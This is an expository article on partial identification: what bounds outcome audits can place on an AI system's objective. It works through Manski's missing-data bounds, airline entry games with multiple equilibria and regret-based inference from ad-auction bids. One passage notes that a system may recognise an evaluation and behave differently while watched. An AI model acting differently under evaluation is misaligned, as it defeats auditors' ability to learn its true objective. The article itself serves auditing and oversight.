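# What outcome audits can establish about an AI system's objective: partial identification, bounds and their use in regulation and liability

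## What an outcome audit sees and what a bound means

In an outcome audit, the auditor has records of outcomes, such as prices, bids, rankings, loan approvals or injuries, but no access to the AI system's code, its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) or the internal documents of the firm that runs it. The auditor tries to infer the system's objective from these records, meaning the quantity, or weighted mix of quantities, that the system acts as if it is maximising. For example, a pricing program may set the prices a profit-maximiser would set even if none of its instructions refer to profit.

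The records usually fit more than one objective. Econometricians, who study how to draw conclusions from economic data, handle such cases with a method called partial identification. They report the whole set of answers consistent with the data and the stated assumptions.

### Why different objectives leave the same records

A constructed example shows the mechanics. Suppose that software in an online shop orders products by a score, w × commission + (1 − w) × buyer satisfaction, with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 10. The auditor knows both quantities and the form of the score, but not the weight w. On one page the software puts a product with commission 2 and satisfaction 8 above a product with commission 6 and satisfaction 6. Their scores are 8 − 6w and 6, so w is at most 1/3. On another page a product with commission 7 and satisfaction 4 stands above one with commission 1 and satisfaction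 5. That order requires 4 + 3w ≥ 5 − 4w, so w is at least 1/7. The auditor can now rule out ranking by commission alone and ranking by satisfaction alone, and every weight between about 0.14 and 0.33 remains possible. Seeing the same two pairs ten thousand more times would add nothing. (Averages can supply inequalities of this kind too, which economists call moment inequalities.)

The sellers then react to the ranking. Those with well-liked products can afford higher commissions and begin to offer them to keep their place on the page. After a year the best-liked products also carry the highest commissions, so every weight from 0 to 1 produces the same order. The software has not changed, but an auditor who has only the later records learns nothing about w, because the sellers have removed the comparisons that would have distinguished one weight from another.

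Language models raise the same difficulty. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that two reward functions (the scores that training pushes a model to maximise) can yield identical outputs during training but encourage very different behaviour once circumstances change. They add that models, users and tasks adapt to one another, which widens the gap between past records and future use.

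When several agents respond to one another, an observer may see only one of the possible outcomes. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates this with the stag hunt. Two hunters both go for the stag, and this is an equilibrium because neither would do better by switching alone. Very different payoffs fit that observation. To use invented numbers, each hunter may earn 4 from a shared stag, 3 from a hare at any time and nothing from chasing the stag alone. Alternatively, hares may be worth nothing, while a lone stag hunter still earns 1. Only a hunter with the first payoffs would switch to hares if the partner looked unreliable. With those payoffs, both hunting hares is also an equilibrium. Economists call a model incomplete when it allows several outcomes without determining which will occur.

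More varied records of an agent's behaviour help narrow down its objective. Several papers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers an agent's objective from its actions, treat the objective as only partially identifiable, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) notes. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) study agents who care about their own reward and, to some degree, about the rewards of others. The same act can then come from a wish to help, to harm or to manipulate. They prove that observing one group leaves an agent's own reward ambiguous even when the observer knows how much weight each agent puts on the others. Regrouping the agents lets the observer rule out more candidate rewards. For example, three agents who play a two-player game can form three pairs, and the observer can reject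 a reward that explains an agent's conduct in one pair but not in another. The proof assumes that the agents know one another's rewards and play an equilibrium, which is a strong assumption for rival firms in an open market.

Mutual influence can defeat the auditor even with no strategy involved. The economist Charles Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, took school achievement as an example. Pupils may do well because their schoolmates do well, or because their schoolmates come from favourable backgrounds. In a simplified form of his model, a pupil's achievement is

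y = α + βm + γv + ηz + chance,

where z is the pupil's own background, v the average background in the school and m the average achievement there. Averaging over the school gives m = (α + (γ + η)v)/(1 − β). So m moves in lockstep with v, and no quantity of outcome data can show which of the two is at work. Manski calls this the reflection problem. With α = 0 and η = 1, for instance, the pair β = 0.5, γ = 0 fits exactly the same records as the pair β = 0, γ = 1. The difference matters for policy. If tutoring directly adds one point to every pupil's achievement, the school average rises by two points when β is 0.5 and by one point when β is 0. An auditor of a platform whose users copy one another's clicks faces much the same tangle.

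A system may also react to the audit. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), inverse reinforcement learning can identify an objective, typically by assuming that the agent behaves the same way however the observer collects the data. That assumption fails when the system recognises an evaluation and the auditor has limited time to watch it, and behaviour alone may not identify a single objective.

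### Identification and sample size

More observations would not resolve these difficulties. Econometricians distinguish statistical imprecision from identification problems, a distinction that Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, traces to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949. Statistical imprecision arises because a sample is finite and shrinks as the sample grows, whereas an identification problem persists even if the sample grows without limit. To study an identification problem, the analyst treats the entire probability distribution behind the observations as known and asks what would remain undetermined.

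A quantity is point identified if unlimited data and the stated assumptions would leave exactly one possible value. It is partially identified if they would rule out some of the values the analyst began with but leave more than one. The remaining values form the identified set, and when that set is an interval, its ends are the bounds.

Frauen and colleagues give an example from model evaluation. A developer scores answers with an automated judge that favours long ones, and the developer has no unbiased human ratings for comparison. Scoring more answers this way makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the judge's bias.

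### A survey with missing answers

The simplest bound of this kind is Manski's bound for missing data, which can be derived from a hypothetical survey. A platform asks a random sample of its users whether they are satisfied. Of those asked, 60% answer, and 70% of those who answer are satisfied. What share of all users is satisfied?

Call the satisfied share among the silent users s. The share among all users is then

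0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × s = 0.42 + 0.4s.

The survey contains no information about s, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Satisfaction among all users therefore lies between 42% and 82%. The width of this interval, 40 points, equals the share of users who did not answer.

If the platform had asked 1,000 users, sampling error would add an uncertainty of about three percentage points either way to the lower end of the interval and a little less to the upper end. With 100,000 users, the uncertainty would fall to about a third of a point, but the interval would still run from 42% to 82%. A higher response rate would narrow it. If 90% answered and 70% of them were satisfied, the interval would run from 63% to 73%.

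Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, gives the general rule that replacing every missing outcome with its lowest possible value produces the lower bound, and replacing each with its highest produces the upper bound. She calls these worst-case bounds because they rest on no assumption about why data are missing. They require outcomes with known limits. If the missing outcomes were money losses with no ceiling, the data alone would place no upper bound on the average loss. Manski showed that the median can still be bounded whenever more than half of the outcomes are recorded.

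The same arithmetic applies to outcomes that never happened. Each person receives only one treatment, so their outcomes under every other treatment are missing data. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the bound on the average if everyone received a given treatment is as wide as the share of people who did not receive it.

The survey interval is sharp because, given the data and assumptions, every value from 42% to 82% could be the true one. An outer bound also contains every possible value but may include impossible ones. "At least 42%", with no upper limit, would be an outer bound here. Analysts can produce an outer bound without noticing, even when they combine sharp bounds. In an example of Molinari's, two thirds of the outcomes are recorded, and they are spread evenly between 0 and 3. She derives a sharp bound on the share of all outcomes below each threshold. Yet a distribution can satisfy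 every one of these bounds and still be impossible. Hers puts only one ninth of all outcomes between 1 and 2, where the recorded outcomes alone account for two ninths. Analysts still use outer bounds because they are often much easier to compute.

### The price of a narrower answer

An auditor will want to narrow an interval forty points wide, but without new data that requires an assumption about the silent users. If they are no more satisfied than the users who answered, s is at most 0.7, and the top of the interval falls from 82% to 70%. The constructed figures below add two further steps.

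| Assumption about users who did not answer | Satisfaction among all users |
|---|---|
| None | 42% to 82% |
| No more satisfied than those who answered | 42% to 70% |
| Also at least half as likely to be satisfied | 56% to 70% |
| Exactly as satisfied as those who answered | 70% |

Inferences become less credible further down the table, as described by Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" (2003): "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." Even the mildest assumption in the table is open to dispute. Contented users may ignore a survey that angry users are eager to fill in. The true figure could then be 75%, which is inside the worst-case interval but outside the narrowed one.

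Survey reports commonly print the last row. Statisticians call its assumption "missing at random". With 100,000 users asked, this assumption would give a figure of 70%, with a margin of about 0.4 points either way that covers only sampling error. The survey data cannot contradict the assumption because they contain nothing about the people it concerns, and Manski considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

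Some assumptions are useful because they allow bounds from several sources to be combined. Manski imagines three doctors whose records bound their patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three intervals, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. Combining bounds can also show that an assumption is false. If a fourth doctor's interval ran from 0.7 to 0.9, no value would fit all four, so the groups could not all have the same chance. An auditor who assumes that a system pursues one objective in every market where it operates can reason in the same way. But an overlap does not prove the assumption true, and if the assumption is false, the overlap is misleadingly narrow.

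Simplicity does not seem to be a good reason for an auditor to choose one objective among those that fit the data. Many scientists would choose the simplest, and Manski quotes AI researchers who call Occam's razor science's most important philosophical tool. He replies that he knows of no serious ground for believing that simpler hypotheses are more often true, and that nobody has shown why choosing one should lead to better decisions. In the online shop example, the ranking weight could be 0.15 or 0.3, and neither is simpler in any sense that would help a regulator.

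### From scattered bounds to a method

Bounds are older than partial identification as a method. The economist Ragnar Frisch published bounds in 1934 for regressions with badly measured variables. In 1954, three statisticians proposed a cautious treatment of survey non-response, but one of them, William Cochran, later played it down because the resulting figures were too large to be useful. The systematic work began with Manski's papers of 1989 and 1990. He started with the problem of finding the chance that a homeless person has a home six months later, when interviewers can no longer locate part of the sample.

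This arithmetic is simple enough that it could have appeared much earlier. In 1992, Manski attributed the delay partly to social scientists' fixation on single answers and their assumption that bounds would be uninformative. Three decades later, there were enough results for Molinari to fill a long handbook chapter, and she concluded from the survey problem that identification "is not a binary event".

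### When a set is enough

A set's usefulness depends on the decision at hand as much as on its width. If a contract requires the platform in the constructed survey to satisfy at least 40% of its users, the 42% to 82% interval shows that it has complied. If the contract requires 85%, the platform is in breach. If it requires 60%, the auditor cannot tell, however many users the platform surveys at the same response rate. An outer bound may be just as useful. In Molinari's example, an easily computed set that contains no negative values is enough to show that a policy has a non-negative effect.

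The usefulness of a bound on an objective also depends on the rule being applied. The online shop's weight on commission lies between 0.14 and 0.33. This is enough to clear the shop under a rule against ranking by commission alone, but it can't show whether the shop complies with a rule that caps the weight at 0.25. In court, the standard of proof helps determine the threshold. In practice, auditors rarely choose the threshold, and the people they study keep adapting while the records accumulate. Under these conditions, when does a set of possible objectives settle a practical question?

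## Airline entry: bounds from a model with several equilibria

Whether an airline can profitably serve a route depends on which rivals serve it, and the rivals' profits depend in turn on whether the airline does. Since about 1990, economists have used records of which carriers fly where to infer how much each carrier's presence reduces the others' profits. This is difficult because the records show only the outcome after the carriers have responded to one another, and the model used to explain them often allows more than one outcome. An auditor of competing software agents would face the same problem, even though managers made the airlines' decisions.

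### Two agents and a missing rule

In a constructed example, two delivery firms each use a software agent to decide which towns to serve. Each town has an appeal of e1 to agent 1 and e2 to agent 2. Agent 1 enters a town without its rival if e1 is above 0, but enters alongside its rival only if e1 is above d1. The threshold d1, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly competition deters agent 1, and is the part of the agent's objective that the auditor wants to know. Agent 2 has its own threshold, d2. Both agents observe e1 and e2 for every town. The auditor sees only which agents enter, and assumes that e1 and e2 are independent and equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1.

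The auditor also assumes that every town is in equilibrium, so that neither agent would gain by changing its decision alone. There are then four cases:

- Neither agent enters if e1 and e2 are both 0 or less. The probability is 1/4.
- Both enter if e1 is above d1 and e2 is above d2. The probability is (1 − d1)(1 − d2)/4.
- If e1 lies between 0 and d1 while e2 lies between 0 and d2, each agent would enter alone but not alongside the other. "Only agent 1" and "only agent 2" are both equilibria. The probability is d1 × d2/4.
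- In every other town exactly one agent enters, and the model determines which.

We call the towns in the third case contested. The model is incomplete because it has no rule for which agent gets a contested town. Economists call such a rule a selection rule. The agent that arrived first might keep the town, or the outcome might depend on accidents that differ from town to town.

The auditor can still limit how often agent 1 should appear alone. "Only agent 1" is an equilibrium whenever e1 is above 0 and e2 is at most d2, which has probability (1 + d2)/4. Agent 1 appears alone that often if it gets every contested town. If it gets none, the contested share drops out. So

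[1 + (1 − d1)d2]/4 ≤ P(only agent 1 enters) ≤ (1 + d2)/4.

These are moment inequalities. Each compares an average from the data, here a share of towns, with a limit that depends on the candidate values of d1 and d2.

Suppose both agents enter in 9% of towns, only agent 1 in 36%, only agent 2 in 30% and neither in 25%. The 9% gives (1 − d1)(1 − d2) = 0.36. For the 36%, the upper limit requires 1 + d2 to be at least 1.44, so d2 is at least 0.44. The lower limit requires (1 − d1)d2 to be at most 0.44. Substituting 0.36/(1 − d2) for 1 − d1 gives 0.36 × d2 ≤ 0.44 × (1 − d2), so d2 is at most 0.55. These limits on d2 imply that d1 lies between 0.20 and about 0.36.

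Each pair of values that fits the records goes with a different division of the contested towns:

| d1 | d2 | Contested towns that agent 1 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.44 | All |
| 0.28 | 0.50 | 57% |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | None |

The contested towns make up 3% to 4% of all towns, but they are the only reason the auditor cannot find d1 and d2 exactly. Assuming that agent 1 always gets them gives d2 = 0.44, and assuming that agent 2 always gets them gives d2 = 0.55. Both values reproduce the records perfectly, so the auditor cannot tell from the records which, if either, is right.

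Some conclusions don't depend on the missing rule. In every pair that fits, d2 exceeds d1 by at least 0.08, so competition deters agent 2 more than agent 1. The auditor can also bound the effect of a policy. Agent 2 now serves 39% of towns. If a regulator required agent 1 to serve every town, agent 2 would enter (1 − d2)/2 of them, or between 22.5% and 28%. If the regulator banned agent 1, agent 2 would serve exactly half of the towns, whatever the values of d1 and d2.

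### Tamer's answer to multiple equilibria

Econometricians had long required a model to assign one outcome to each set of circumstances. Molinari explains that an entry game meets this requirement only if at least one player's entry makes no difference to the other, which rules out the effect under study. Elie Tamer's *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (2003) distinguished two kinds of model that break the requirement: incoherent models, which are consistent with no mapping from circumstances to outcomes, and incomplete models, which may be consistent with several. Tamer showed that an incomplete two-player game still yields inequalities that its parameters must satisfy.

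Earlier researchers had mostly completed the model by adding assumptions. One approach used only the number of entrants, which is the same in both equilibria of a contested town. In the delivery example, the count gives one equation, (1 − d1)(1 − d2) = 0.36, for two unknowns. An analyst who also assumes that the agents are equally sensitive gets 0.40 for both. That answer fits the number of entrants exactly but contradicts the records of which agent entered, because with thresholds of 0.40 agent 1 could be alone in at most 35% of towns, and the records show 36%.

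Other researchers assumed a rule for which equilibrium occurs. Steven Berry's 1992 airline study tried two, one in which the incumbent moves first and one in which the most profitable carrier does. According to Molinari, the choice of rule can noticeably change the results, and there may be no reason in theory or data to prefer one rule over another.

Tamer also gave conditions under which the inequalities narrow to a single answer. They require a factor that directly affects one player's profit but not the other's, and varies enough to determine the first player's decision by itself. Suppose that in some towns a large subsidy makes agent 1 enter whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 then faces an ordinary decision with a known rival. If it enters 26% of those towns, (1 − d2)/2 is 0.26, so d2 is 0.48 and d1 is about 0.31. An auditor who can arrange such a subsidy, or find one in the records, doesn't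 need to know who gets the contested towns.

### Six carriers and 2,742 markets

Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, applied these inequalities to US airline markets. Their data come from the second quarter of 2001 and cover 2,742 markets, each defined as a trip between two airports in either direction, with or without a change of plane. They treat American, Delta, United and Southwest as separate players, group four medium-sized national carriers into a fifth and group the small low-cost carriers into a sixth. Each of the six players may be present or absent, so a market can have any of 64 structures.

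They do not observe profits, so they assume that a carrier serves a market only if it would not lose money there. They also assume that profit depends on market size, distance, the carrier's costs, its presence at the two airports, the rivals it meets and factors that only the airlines observe. For each candidate set of parameters, they draw those unobserved factors at random many times and check which of the 64 structures are equilibria in each draw. Every equilibrium structure counts towards the upper limit on its own predicted frequency, and it also counts towards the lower limit if it is the only equilibrium in that draw. A candidate fits if the actual frequency of every structure lies between its two limits in markets of every type.

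Multiple equilibria are far more common here than in the delivery example. When carriers can differ in how they affect rivals, Ciliberto and Tamer's simulations produce equilibria with different numbers of carriers in 52% of markets. For instance, one equilibrium may have a single large airline and another two small ones. Counting entrants therefore no longer avoids the problem.

Their estimates of how much each carrier's presence lowers its rivals' profits are 95% confidence intervals on an arbitrary scale, on which a more negative number means a stronger effect:

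| Carrier present | With airport presence in the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| American | −10.9 to −8.8 | −11.4 to −9.7 |
| Delta | −10.0 to −8.6 | −12.5 to −11.1 |
| United | −10.1 to −4.9 | −10.7 to −8.4 |
| Medium-sized carriers | −11.5 to −9.4 | −11.9 to −10.4 |
| Southwest | −12.9 to −11.0 | −12.5 to −10.6 |
| Small low-cost carriers | −19.6 to −14.6 | −11.5 to −8.9 |

Every interval lies below zero in both versions of the model, so the finding that entry hurts rivals does not depend on a selection rule or on the choice of version. The ranking of the effects is less secure. The small low-cost carriers clearly have the strongest effect in the middle column, but their interval overlaps American's in the last column. Ciliberto and Tamer estimated the second version because the first takes each airline's airport presence as given, and airlines may choose that presence when they plan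 their networks.

They then used the model to predict the effect of repealing the Wright Amendment of 1979, which restricted flights from Dallas Love Field to a few nearby states. In their preferred version, repeal would cut the share of unserved markets out of Love Field by 62% to 65%, a range that covers all parameter values in the estimated set. If the model assumes that the hidden influences on the carriers are independent of one another, the range is 67% to 74%. If it omits airport presence, the range is 57% to 63%. The first two ranges do not overlap, so at least one of them must be wrong. Each range allows for every selection rule but assumes that the rest of its model is correct, and here those other assumptions affect the prediction more than the selection rule does.

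Ciliberto and Tamer worried that these figures might be too high. They found on Southwest's website that, since a partial repeal in 2006, the airline had begun one-stop or connecting service between Love Field and 43 cities beyond the old limits. This supports the direction of the prediction but is little evidence of its size. Their model also ignores prices. Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer modelled entry and pricing together in *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets* (2021). They found that ignoring the airlines' choice of markets biases estimates of how strongly demand responds to price.

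### Why the airline region is an outer one

When two players each choose whether to enter, Tamer's inequalities give the sharp set, so every pair on the curve in the delivery example could be true. Molinari explains that with more players the same method gives only an outer region, because it checks market structures one at a time.

Checking each structure separately can miss contradictions between them. Suppose that for some candidate the model allows structure A or B in half of all markets, and C or D in the other half. Each structure could account for anything from 0% to 50% of markets. Records with 40% A, 40% B, 10% C and 10% D therefore pass all four checks, even though A and B together make up 80% of markets and the model allows them at most 50%. Finding the sharp set therefore requires checking groups of structures as well as single ones. With 64 structures, there are more than 10¹⁹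 possible groups. Molinari and two co-authors published a general way to describe the sharp set in 2011, but it can still require heavy computation.

If the model is right, the outer region is enough to show that Delta's entry lowers its rivals' profits. But an outer region is worse than the sharp set at detecting a false model. In the schematic case, a candidate inconsistent with the records would pass the checks on single structures.

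### Building a confidence set

So far we have treated the recorded shares in the delivery example as exact. In a sample, they differ from the true shares by chance, so a candidate that slightly violates an inequality may still be the true one. The standard method is to score each candidate by adding up its violations. A candidate that satisfies every inequality scores zero, and the confidence set contains every candidate whose score is small enough for chance to explain.

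The candidate with both thresholds at 0.40 allows agent 1 to be alone in at most 35% of towns, but the records show 36%. With 2,742 towns, the number of markets in the airline study, the standard error of the 36% is about 0.9 points, so the one-point violation could easily be sampling error and the candidate is not rejected. With 40,000 towns, the standard error is 0.24 points and the candidate is rejected. The auditor therefore needs the larger sample before claiming that competition deters agent 2 more than agent 1, even though the claim is true of every pair in the identified set.

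Ciliberto and Tamer set their cutoff by subsampling, recomputing the score on many smaller samples drawn from the data to see how much it varies by chance. They report the smallest box that contains the resulting region, which can include combinations of parameter values that the region excludes. In the delivery example, d1 = 0.20 and d2 = 0.44 are both within their ranges, but together they imply that both agents enter 11% of towns rather than 9%.

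An analyst must also decide whether the confidence set should contain the true value or the entire identified set with 95% probability. In the earlier survey of 1,000 users, where satisfaction lay between 42% and 82%, a confidence interval for the true value runs from 39.4% to 84.0%, and one for the entire set from 38.9% to 84.4%. The first can be shorter because the true value can't be close to both ends at once, so an error at only one end can exclude it. Ciliberto and Tamer aim to cover the true value. Molinari reports an argument that policymakers who want robust decisions may prefer to cover the entire set.

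Even precise inequalities can leave the ends of a set hard to estimate. Kaido, Molinari and Stoye (2021), in *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification*, draw a set that narrows to a thin tip where two curves meet. A small error in either curve can cut off much of the tip, so the estimate of the set's highest value may be far too low.

### When a false assumption makes the set narrow

A narrow set may mean that the data are informative, or that the model is wrong. To see how a wrong model can produce a narrow set, suppose the delivery firms operate in three regions. In each region, both agents enter 9% of towns and neither enters 25%.

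| Region | Only agent 1 | Only agent 2 | Range for d2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 36% | 30% | 0.44 to 0.55 |
| East | 38.5% | 27.5% | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| South | 39.75% | 26.25% | 0.59 to 0.62 |

An analyst who assumes that the agents have the same thresholds in North and East takes the overlap of the two ranges and reports that d2 lies between 0.54 and 0.55. But if the thresholds differ, with d2 at 0.45 in North and 0.58 in East, the reported range contains neither value. The reported range is narrow because the two regional ranges barely overlap. If agent 1 had been alone in 39% of East's towns instead of 38.5%, they would not have overlapped at all.

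Assumptions about the shape of a relationship can have the same effect. Molinari describes a result by Maria Ponomareva and Tamer (2011) on fitting a straight line when the data place the outcome only within a range. Suppose the average outcome lies between 0 and 2 when some factor x is 0, between 2 and 4 when x is 1, and between 0 and 2 again when x is 2. The only straight line through all three ranges is a flat one at 2. An analyst who assumes a straight line therefore reports that line with no uncertainty, even though the data allow a range two units wide at each point and the true averages might be 1, 3 and 1.

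Outer regions can also be misleadingly tight when the model is wrong. In the delivery example, North and South have no value of d2 in common, so the assumption that all three regions share the same thresholds is false. Yet an analyst who uses only North and East reports 0.54 to 0.55, while one who uses only East and South reports 0.59 to 0.60, and these ranges do not overlap. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) contains a general theorem about this problem for models that combine several bounds on one quantity. If no value satisfies all the restrictions, analysts who each use only some of them can get precise answers that contradict one another. A tight outer region is therefore weak evidence unless the analyst also knows that the sharp set is not empty.

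### Checking the model

The most direct check is whether any candidate fits the data. In the delivery example, exactly 25% of towns should have no entrant, whatever the thresholds. If a large sample showed 30%, no pair of values would fit. The auditor would know that an assumption was false but not which one. Appeal might not be spread evenly between −1 and 1, or e1 and e2 might move together. The agents might also not be in equilibrium, which some methods for ad auctions do not assume.

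Because a set can also be empty by chance, econometricians have turned this check into a formal test. A simple version rejects the model if the confidence set is empty. Molinari notes that Bugni, Canay and Shi (2015) devised a more powerful test of whether even the best candidate's violations are too large to be due to chance. The simple version can't be used with Ciliberto and Tamer's confidence region, because they measure each candidate's score relative to the lowest score found, so the best candidate always stays in, however badly it fits. They use the lowest score to compare versions of their model, and leave the treatment of misspecification to later research. They also report that one of the model's predicted equilibria matches the actual structure in about a third of markets, even though a match with any of several predictions counts as a success.

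When the estimated set is empty, an analyst can loosen all the inequalities just enough for some candidate to fit. According to *Simple Inference on Functionals of Set-Identified Parameters Defined by Linear Moments* (2018), the loosening needed shrinks quickly as the sample grows if the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the procedure still gives an answer, but only about a "pseudo-true" value, the one that best fits the loosened model. For example, widening the ranges for North and South by 0.02 at each end would make them meet at 0.57, a compromise that need not describe the agents in either region.

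These tests detect only false assumptions that the records can contradict, which Molinari calls refutable. Even a refutable assumption may be slightly false without making the set empty, and confidence sets can then miss the true value more often than their stated 5%. The analyst who wrongly assigns every contested town to agent 1 would pass all these tests with any number of towns, because the answer of 0.44 reproduces the records exactly.

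## Ad auctions: what bidding software reveals about an advertiser's value

The airline bounds depend on the assumption that every market is in equilibrium, which is hard to defend for the auctions that place ads beside search results. Every search triggers a new auction, new campaigns start daily, and software may change an advertiser's bid several times an hour. In the survey *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) notes that bids in such auctions move in cycles and look like the output of algorithms.

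In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) replace equilibrium with the weaker assumption that a bidder learns well enough to earn nearly as much as it would have by always making the best single bid. From this they bound the value of a click to the advertiser, the unknown part of the bidding software's objective. They study each bidder separately and take its rivals' bids from the records, so they don't need a rule for choosing among several equilibria.

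### The generalised second-price auction

In a generalised second-price auction, each advertiser bids an amount per click. The platform multiplies each bid by a coefficient for that advertiser to get a score, and gives the most prominent position to the advertiser with the highest score. An advertiser pays only when a user clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept its position, subject to a minimum set by the platform.

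In a constructed example, advertiser A bids 2.00 with a coefficient of 1, so its score is 2.0. Advertiser B has a score of 1.8 and advertiser C a score of 1.2. A takes the top position and pays 1.80 per click. If users click A's ad in 10% of auctions, A spends 0.18 per auction. With a bid of 1.50, A would have come second and paid 1.20 per click. If users click 7% of ads in that position, A would have spent 0.084 per auction. The top position therefore brings A 0.03 more clicks per auction and costs 0.096 more, or 3.20 per extra click. The extra clicks are expensive because moving up raises the price of all of A's clicks.

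If a click is worth 3.00 to A, bidding the full 3.00 would win the top position but earn A less profit than second place. Advertisers therefore have a reason to bid less than a click is worth to them, so an auditor can't assume that their bids equal their values.

### Regret in place of equilibrium

A bidder's payoff is the value of its clicks minus their cost. Its learning regret is the extra payoff per auction it would have earned by always using the fixed bid that, in hindsight, was best against its rivals' actual bids. A bidder in a stable equilibrium has no regret, but a bidder whose bids keep changing can also have little regret.

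Simple learning rules can keep regret low. One of them, exponential weights, makes the software more likely to choose bids that would have paid well in the past. Hartline proves that if the software learns after each round what every possible bid would have earned, its expected regret per round is at most

2h × √(ln k / n),

where h is the largest possible payoff in a round, k the number of possible bids and n the number of rounds. For software that chooses among 60 bids once an hour for a week, the limit is about 31% of h. After 10,000 rounds it is about 4%. Actual regret may be far below these limits, but an auditor with a week of records can't take it to be zero. As Hartline puts it, the analyst is willing to assume that regret is low but does not generally know how low.

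### One inequality for each alternative bid

Nekipelov and colleagues therefore treat both the value of a click, v, and the regret, r, as unknown. For each alternative bid, they calculate how many more clicks per auction it would have brought and how much more it would have cost. If the bidder's regret is at most r, then

v × (extra clicks) ≤ extra cost + r.

In a second constructed example, a higher bid would have brought 0.02 more clicks per auction for 0.04 more in cost. So 0.02v ≤ 0.04 + r, and v is at most 2 + r/0.02. A lower bid would have brought 0.03 fewer clicks and saved 0.03. So −0.03v ≤ −0.03 + r, and v is at least 1 − r/0.03. The range of possible values depends on how much regret the auditor allows:

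| Regret allowed per auction | Value per click |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.005 | 0.83 to 2.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 to 2.5 |
| 0.03 | 0 to 3.5 |

With no limit on regret, the records would rule out no value at all.

On a graph with value and regret as its axes, each alternative bid gives a straight line that rules out the pairs on one side of it. The pairs that satisfy every inequality form the rationalisable set. This set is convex, meaning that any pair on the straight line between two members is also a member, because if two pairs are on the permitted side of any line, so is everything between them. In the example, a value of 1 with regret 0 and a value of 2.5 with regret 0.01 both fit the records, so the pair halfway between them, 1.75 with regret 0.005, must fit too. For any given regret, the possible values therefore form a single interval, and the auditor needs to compute only its two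 ends. Nekipelov and colleagues point out that in other games the set may have any shape.

The extra clicks and costs are averages, so these are moment inequalities like those for airline entry. If the auditor works from a sample of auctions, the error in the estimated set is, under mild conditions, roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about eight times as many auctions. The error shrank only slightly faster with an earlier method that assumed equilibrium, so the weaker assumption loses little precision.

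The two lines in the example cross at a value of 1.4 and a regret of −0.012. Regret can be negative because software that varies its bids may do better than any fixed bid, for instance by bidding more in hours when clicks are cheap. It may also do worse. Suppose that for another ad a higher bid would have brought 0.04 more clicks for 0.04 more in cost, and a lower bid 0.02 fewer clicks for 0.03 less. No value is consistent with zero regret, because it would have to be both at most 1 and at least 1.5. The smallest regret consistent with these figures is about 0.007, at a value of 1.17.

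### Nine accounts on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose nine advertising accounts in the same industry that changed their bids often, which suggested that software was setting the bids. Each account had many listings, each pairing an ad with a keyword. They assumed that one algorithm set the bids for all the listings in an account.

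Nekipelov and colleagues reported a single point for each listing because a two-dimensional set is hard to summarise. They chose the value at which the bidder's regret was smallest as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. At these values, bids averaged about 60% of the advertiser's value. The smallest regret was practically zero or negative in almost 30% of listings, and spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40% of the best fixed bid's payoff in the rest. They suggest that bidding had reached a stable state in about half of the listings and that bidders in many others were still learning, although they found regret near zero in only about 30%.

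The 60% figure depends on which point is chosen. Hartline calls the lowest-regret point a reasonable choice, but choosing it assumes that the bidder was as successful as the records allow. Suppose that the bidder in the second constructed example bid 0.84 on average. At the lowest-regret value of 1.4, its bids are 60% of its value. If the auditor instead accepts any value consistent with zero regret, the bids are between 42% and 84% of value. With regret of up to 0.01, the range is 34% to 126%, so the auditor can't even tell whether the software bids below value. The Bing sets may be much narrower, because every alternative bid adds an inequality and the example has only two. The reported averages don't show how wide the Bing sets are.

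### Players whose true values were known

Nobody outside the advertisers' firms knew the true values on Bing. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) tested the method on players whose values they had set themselves. They put 120 people in groups of five, and each group took part in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player. Half of the players bid in generalised second-price auctions. The others bid under a payment rule that makes bidding one's true value always the best strategy.

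The players never settled into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more often as the session went on, even under the rule that rewards truthful bidding. In the generalised second-price sessions, the bids met the conditions of one standard equilibrium method without adjustment in only 13.3% of auctions.

Nisan and Noti used the second half of each session to estimate each player's value as the one that gave the least regret. In the generalised second-price auctions, the typical error was 25.5% of the true value. Two methods that assume equilibrium had errors of 28.9% and 30.6%, and the regret method's advantage was statistically significant only over the less accurate one. Under the truthful rule, the regret method and an average of the player's bids both had an error of 23.4%. Dropping the equilibrium assumption therefore did not make the estimates worse, but an error of about a quarter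 is still large.

The errors also depended on how much a player's clicks were worth. Players with the highest value earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have brought them, while those with the lowest value earned less than half of what theirs would have. Low-value players kept bidding for prominent positions that were not worth the price to them, which led the method to overestimate their value. In the generalised second-price auctions, its estimates for the lowest-value players averaged 137% of their true value, or about 29 coins per click instead of 21. This was higher than the true value of the next group up.

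An auditor would have seen no sign of a problem in the estimates, because exactly one value gave the least regret for 119 of the 120 players. The rationalisable set contained each player's true value, since it includes every combination of value and regret that fits the bids. But to include the true values of the lowest group, an auditor would have had to allow regret of more than half the best payoff, and so accept a much wider range of possible values.

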